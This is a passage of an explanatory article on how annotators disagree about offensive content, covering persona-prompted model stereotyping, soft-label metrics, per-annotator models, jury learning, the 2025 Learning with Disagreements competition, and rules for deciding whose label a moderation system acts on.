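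They conclude that prompting moves a model towards a stereotype. Black annotators rated offensiveness about 0.21 points above the average, but a Black profile in the prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.32 points. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, yet an Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

These figures mix two effects, because adding almost any profile made the models rate emails as more polite. Subtracting one profile's effect from another's roughly removes that general push and leaves the difference that the models assume between the groups. The table does this for offensiveness, in points on the five-point scale:

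| Difference in offensiveness ratings | Real annotators | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Asian minus White | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Women minus men | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The base models reproduced the difference between Black and White annotators almost exactly, while the instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by about half. The real difference is uncertain, though, because the data include only about 30 Black annotators. The evidence against the prompts is stronger for gender, because POPQUORN has many more women than Black annotators. Women's ratings hardly differ from men's, but the instruction-tuned models produced a larger difference.

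That assumption may have some basis elsewhere. Women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive in Sap and colleagues' study, and in HaHackathon they reported more personal hurt from jokes. A model could have learned a real tendency and applied it to comments where it doesn't hold.

On politeness, the same subtraction makes the Asian profile look more accurate and the Black profile less accurate. Asian annotators rated emails 0.10 points lower than White annotators did, and the instruction-tuned models rated them 0.09 points lower with an Asian profile than with a White one. Black annotators rated emails 0.12 points higher than White annotators did, but the models rated them 0.19 points lower with a Black profile than with a White one.

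A model can adjust its rating by the correct difference between groups and still end up further from the ratings of the group named in the prompt. The instruction-tuned models seem to have rated comments as too offensive before the prompt mentioned anyone. If a model rates a comment 2.5 without a profile and Black annotators rate it 2.1, adding the correct 0.2 points for a Black profile raises the model's error from 0.4 to 0.6. Part of the loss of accuracy for Black annotators may therefore come from a flagging threshold that was already too low, which a developer could correct without changing the profile.

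Stereotyping can also mean treating a group as if all its members agreed. On the comment about abortion laws discussed earlier, two of the four women chose "not offensive at all" but one chose "very offensive". Given a woman's profile, Llama 3.1 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and almost none on "very offensive". This is only one example, but it shows how a prompted model can match a group's most common answer and still miss the answer of the woman who was most offended.

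## Can a model learn the disagreement, and whose label should it act on?

A model can learn how particular people tend to label texts if it has seen enough of their labels. So far, models have learned little that helps them predict the labels of new people, even when given those people's age, gender, race and education. Better predictions also wouldn't settle whose label a model should act on. If a model correctly predicts that 40% of people will find a joke offensive, a platform still has to decide whether to remove it.

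The methods below belong to perspectivism, an approach that treats annotators' disagreement as information to model rather than as error to remove. They all need disaggregated labels. Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed more than 110 papers in *Beyond Consensus* and report that a shortage of these labels has held the field back.

### Learning the share of people who object

The simplest method changes only what the model learns to predict. In the earlier example, four of the ten people found the joke offensive, so an ordinary classifier learns the gold label "not offensive". With a soft label, it learns the proportions, 40% offensive and 60% not.

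Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no question, where q is the actual share of people who object and p is the predicted share, the formula is:

cross-entropy = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose 40% of people object to a text, and one model predicts 40% while another predicts 5%. Both predictions are below half, so both give the label "not offensive" and count as correct against the gold label. Accuracy is therefore the same for a model that predicts a divided audience and one that predicts almost nobody will mind, but their cross-entropies against the actual split are 0.67 and 1.23.

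Cross-entropy has its own faults. A perfect prediction scores 0.67 on this joke but 0 on a joke that offends nobody, so a dataset full of divisive jokes makes every model look worse. It also penalises errors of the same size unequally, as the last two rows show:

| Predicted share offended | Majority label | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Not offensive | 0.67 | 0 |
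| 5% | Not offensive | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 75% | Offensive | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. A perfect prediction always scores 0, and the two predictions that miss by 35 points score the same.

No measure can remove the sampling noise in the shares. If 40% of a large population would object to a joke, the share in a random group of five people would differ from 40% by about 17 points on average. A model that correctly predicted 40% for the population would therefore look wrong on many such jokes.

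### One output per annotator

A predicted share gives no information about who objects. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model that predicts each annotator's label separately:

1. A language model that all annotators share, BERT from 2018, turns a post into a list of numbers.
2. Each annotator has a small output layer that turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label.
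3. During training, each label adjusts both the shared model and the layer of the person who gave it.
4. For a new post, the model predicts a label for every annotator and takes a majority vote.

They tested the model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. Its F1 score for matching the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Training a separate model for each annotator took seven times as long and scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

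The new model had a higher F1 score than the ordinary classifier but found only 60% of the posts that the majority considered hateful, compared with 69% for the ordinary classifier. Its F1 score was higher because it was right more often when it flagged a post. It missed, for example, "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which everyone who labelled it had called hate speech. For that post, 44% of the model's outputs predicted "hate speech". A developer could catch it without retraining by flagging any post for which at least 40% of outputs predict hate speech, though this would also flag more harmless posts.

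In tests on six emotions in Reddit comments, the model beat the ordinary classifier on only two, or on four after Davani and colleagues left out annotators with few labels. The ranges of scores largely overlapped.

The model was more consistently useful for predicting which posts would divide people. On the Gab posts and nearly all the emotion tests, its predicted disagreement matched the annotators' actual disagreement better than standard measures of classifier confidence did.

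A separate layer for each person becomes unwieldy when a dataset has thousands of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains on each group's labels. This approach beat both majority voting and modelling every annotator, and it took fewer resources to train than modelling every annotator. However, someone who agrees with nobody still has to go into a group, which may hide that person's views, as majority voting does.

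### What survey answers and demographics add

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to predict people's ratings from what they say about themselves. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people in the United States. Before each comment, they added sentences about the rater's demographics, experiences and opinions, such as whether the rater had seen toxic comments and considered them a problem. They then trained RoBERTa to predict that person's rating. A second model identified the group a comment targeted, so that the system could predict how members of that group would rate it.

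The average error in predicting one person's rating fell by 22%, from 0.88 to 0.69 points. The error in predicting the targeted group's average rating also fell by 22%, from 0.76 to 0.59.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used the same comments but a different kind of model. The table compares average errors for individual ratings:

| Information besides the comment | Fleisig and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
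|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Demographics | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | – |
| Demographics and the annotator's identity | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The studies agree about demographics but not about the identity of individual raters. Fleisig and colleagues wrote each rater's identification number into the text, while Gordon and colleagues had their model learn a set of numbers describing each rater. Most raters had rated only about 20 comments, which may be too few for a text model to learn what an arbitrary number means.

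The 22% gain may come from the model learning how individual annotators rate comments, rather than how people with similar survey answers and demographics do. Fewer than 9% of the combinations of survey answers and demographics belonged to more than one annotator, so a combination usually identified a single person. The test set also held out comments but not annotators, so the model could be tested on people whose ratings it had trained on.

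Some of the smaller results look unstable. Adding only a person's gender raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, although the model could have ignored gender and done no worse than before.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, 2023) tested what demographics add once a model has a person's labels. They took 5,002 annotators from the same dataset and gave each their own output layer, as Davani and colleagues had done. They then added a layer shared by everyone in a group, such as all women. As a control, they randomly assigned people to groups of the same sizes.

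The real groups were no better than random ones for predicting labels. F1 scores were 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random groups for men's labels, and 62.3 and 62.4 for women's labels. No difference was significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

The title refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of their group. If a model has 20 labels from one woman, those labels already reflect any influence her gender has on her judgement. However, Orlikowski and colleagues did not test politics or race. Sap and colleagues had linked politics to ratings of racist posts, and race was the most useful single demographic characteristic in Fleisig and colleagues' study.

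*Beyond Demographics*, a later study by Orlikowski and others, did include race. The researchers fine-tuned the 2024 model Llama 3 8B on ratings of offensiveness, safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. They gave some versions the annotator's age, gender, race and education, some an identification number for the annotator, and some both.

When the model predicted how annotators from its training data would rate new texts, including their demographics helped, but including their identification numbers helped much more. Adding demographics to the identification numbers made no substantial difference. Neither helped noticeably when the model predicted ratings by people who were not in the training data.

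Another test showed that demographics had seemed useful because the model was using them to recognise individuals. Demographics improved predictions mainly for people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, such as the only Black man in his sixties with a college degree. They produced no consistent gain for people with common combinations.

The offensiveness data included only 183 people for training, far too few to learn how most combinations of age, race and education affect ratings. But the sentiment data had 1,036, and demographics didn't help predict new people's ratings there either. Demographics therefore seem unlikely to improve these predictions much on ordinary texts, though they might on texts that attack a particular group, where people's backgrounds may matter more.

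### Results of the 2025 competition

Teams in the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition used the same four datasets to predict both each annotator's label and the share of annotators who chose each answer. The datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so the results are only indirect evidence about offence.

A team called Opt-ICL came first in both tasks. It trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets that keep each annotator's labels separate, and then on the competition data. To predict an annotator's label, it included as many of that person's earlier labels in the prompt as possible. The team found that these examples greatly improved predictions and that demographics made almost no difference.

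*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* compares the teams with a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Lower numbers are better:

| Prediction | Baseline | Opt-ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Irony, shares of annotators (Manhattan distance) | .518 | .422 |
| Irony, individual labels (share wrong) | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm, shares of annotators (Wasserstein distance) | 1.170 | .746 |
| Sarcasm, individual ratings (average error as a share of the scale) | 23.9% | 15.6% |

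The Wasserstein distance suits rating scales because, when the true rating is 6, it penalises a prediction of 5 less than a prediction of 1. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with the Wasserstein and Manhattan distances.

No other team significantly beat the baseline on individual irony labels. The organisers suspect that the irony dataset's 506 annotators made the task hard, but Opt-ICL did much better on the sarcasm dataset, which had 872. The type of answer may explain more, because a model can learn from ratings on a six-point scale that someone usually gives high numbers, whereas yes-or-no labels reveal less about a person's habits.

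Other teams' results show that the best method depends on the data. A team using the older RoBERTa found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions. On the two smallest datasets, where the same four annotators labelled nearly everything, a small model based on BERT beat the larger language models at predicting individual labels. The small model also used the annotators' written explanations for their labels, which a moderation system would rarely have.

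Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition can't show how well the systems would predict a new user's judgements.

### Whose judgements are hardest to predict?

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) compared 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others who had labelled the same texts, and how many texts the annotator had left unlabelled. They then used a regression to estimate how each measure was related to the algorithms' errors for that annotator.

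Algorithms did worse on people who disagreed more with others. A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in squared error (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033), on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. When both predictions and labels are yes or no, that means about 2.5 more wrong answers per 100.

Lowmanstone and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms tend to favour people with popular opinions, which would be a serious fault in methods meant to preserve minority views. But people also disagree with others when they are careless or change their minds, and no algorithm can predict random answers. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four tasks. If a person's two answers to the same yes-or-no question differ that often, no model could predict their next answer correctly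 more than about 85% of the time.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking annotators to label some texts twice. If people who gave the same unpopular answer both times were still harder to predict, carelessness would not be the reason.

Predictions were not significantly worse for annotators who had supplied fewer labels (estimated effect 0.001, interval −0.001 to 0.003). Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who withhold data are unlikely to get much worse predictions, but acknowledge that they measured only a correlation. The result also provides the least evidence about people with very few labels, because the regression gave more weight to annotators with more labels in the test set. Removing some of a person's labels and retraining the algorithms would be a better test.

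Lowmanstone and colleagues recommend that dataset creators who want high model performance use guidelines that increase agreement between annotators. This could improve scores by removing the disagreement that perspectivist models are supposed to learn. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed criteria greatly increased agreement, but they did so by asking annotators to apply a rule instead of giving their own opinion.

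### Choosing who sits on the jury

Once a model can predict individual annotators' labels, a developer can choose whose predicted labels count. Gordon and colleagues do this with a method they call jury learning. The developer assigns seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The system draws annotators at random to fill the seats, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median jury's verdict.

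In the ten-person example, one of seven members of group A and all three members of group B found the joke offensive. Suppose a larger dataset contains many people from both groups, who take offence at the same rates as in the example. A jury with six members from each group would cast, on average, 6/7 + 6 of its twelve votes for "offensive", or about 57%. The original figure was 40%, so equal representation changes the average majority verdict from "not offensive" to "offensive".

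About 60% of juries would include at least one offended member of A and so have a majority for "offensive". The other 40% would split six to six. The median jury would vote seven to five for "offensive".

The system can also look for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse its verdict. Here, moving one seat from B to A produces an even split on average, and moving two lowers the expected vote to 43%. This shows a developer that the verdict depends on who sits on the jury.

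Jury learning predicted Black annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.65 points, compared with 1.12 for an ordinary classifier. For White annotators the error fell less, from 0.87 to 0.60. Accuracy for Black annotators matters because including Black jurors is of little use if the model can't predict how they would vote.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 online moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform and analysed the choices of 16. The annotators in the original dataset were 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts.

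The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Some jury seats also rely on very few people. In Orlikowski and colleagues' sample from the same dataset, only 23 of 5,002 annotators were non-binary, so the predicted opinions of a few individuals would have to represent the whole group.

### Which rule should decide?

More accurate predictions can't choose between ways of settling a disagreement. Xu and Jurgens found that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without specifying what outcome would be fair. If the ten-person joke mocks group B, several plausible rules lead to different results:

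| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of the ten people | Keep the joke |
| Priority for the targeted group | Remove it |
| Written policy | Depends on what the joke says |
| Personal filters | Hide it from people likely to object |
| Human review | A moderator decides |

**Majority rule** gives most people the label they prefer on any one joke, and it is easy to check. But over many jokes, a minority that usually votes together can lose every time, even on jokes about itself. Supporters can reply that any other system gives some people's votes extra weight, and someone has to decide whose. That is a good argument for recruiting annotators who resemble a platform's users, but it doesn't help a group that would be outvoted even in a perfectly representative sample.

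**Priority for the targeted group** addresses that problem directly. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the group would suffer the harm and usually have the most relevant experience. But the rule could let powerful people block criticism, for instance if clergy could veto jokes about priests who abuse children. Members of a group often disagree with each other, and some comments set two groups against each other. The system also has to identify the target, and Fleisig and colleagues' model named exactly the right groups for only 58 of 100 comments.

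Fleisig and colleagues propose flagging comments for human moderators when the targeted group's predicted view differs from the majority's, rather than giving the group a veto. They also warn against using predictions instead of recruiting members of the group. Flagging is a sensible use of an imperfect prediction, but the moderator still needs some basis for deciding.

A written policy can provide a standard for choosing which label to act on. Decisions then depend on what a text says instead of a vote, and people can read the policy and object to it. Critics can answer that whoever writes the policy still chooses whose standards to adopt, and that models may apply it unevenly. Wang and Song found that adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex did not close the gap in detecting hatred of women. Defenders can reply that a written rule makes such failures easier to prove, because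 without one a developer can dismiss a missed insult as a difference of opinion. This defence is strongest for threats and explicit abuse. People will disagree about whether a borderline joke is "demeaning" just as they disagreed about whether it was offensive.

Personal filters let people set their own flagging thresholds, so nobody has to accept another group's taste. But if a filter hides a sexist joke from the women it offends, the men who enjoy it still see it. Ford and Ferguson's experiment suggests that this matters, because people hostile to women became more tolerant of a sexist supervisor after such jokes. A platform could remove the worst material for everyone and use filters for the rest.

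Filters also need information about each user. *Beyond Demographics* suggests that asking for a new user's age, gender, race and education wouldn't help much, so the user would have to label some examples. The runner-up in the 2025 competition used ten examples per annotator. On irony, it got 30.0% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, so ten examples may not be enough for subtle jokes.

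Platforms can use predicted disagreement to select **contested cases for human review**. Davani and colleagues measure it by multiplying the predicted share who object by the predicted share who don't, which gives 0 for a unanimous prediction and 0.25 for an even split. On the Gab posts, the average was 0.049 when their model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. The two predictions for the ten-person joke, 40% and 5%, give 0.24 and 0.05. A platform that sent everything above 0.15 to a moderator would therefore review the joke under the first prediction but not the second, although both give the same majority label.

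Review moves the decision to a moderator, who also has a background and opinions. It can also miss the posts that most need it if models predict dissenters poorly, as Lowmanstone and colleagues found, and so expect agreement where a minority would object. Davani and colleagues' model made some of its mistakes where it predicted almost no disagreement. Platforms can reduce this risk by also reviewing a random sample of apparently uncontroversial posts and including members of targeted groups among the reviewers. Moderators can also check who is speaking and to whom, which may settle whether a slur is reclaimed.

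The best rule for choosing whose label to act on depends on how the label will be used. Removing a post affects everyone who might have read it, so the platform owes people a reason they can challenge. The easiest approach to defend is a written policy, with human review when the model predicts that people will disagree or that the targeted group will object. Choosing which harmless joke to show someone first mainly affects that person, so a personal filter makes more sense there than the majority's label.
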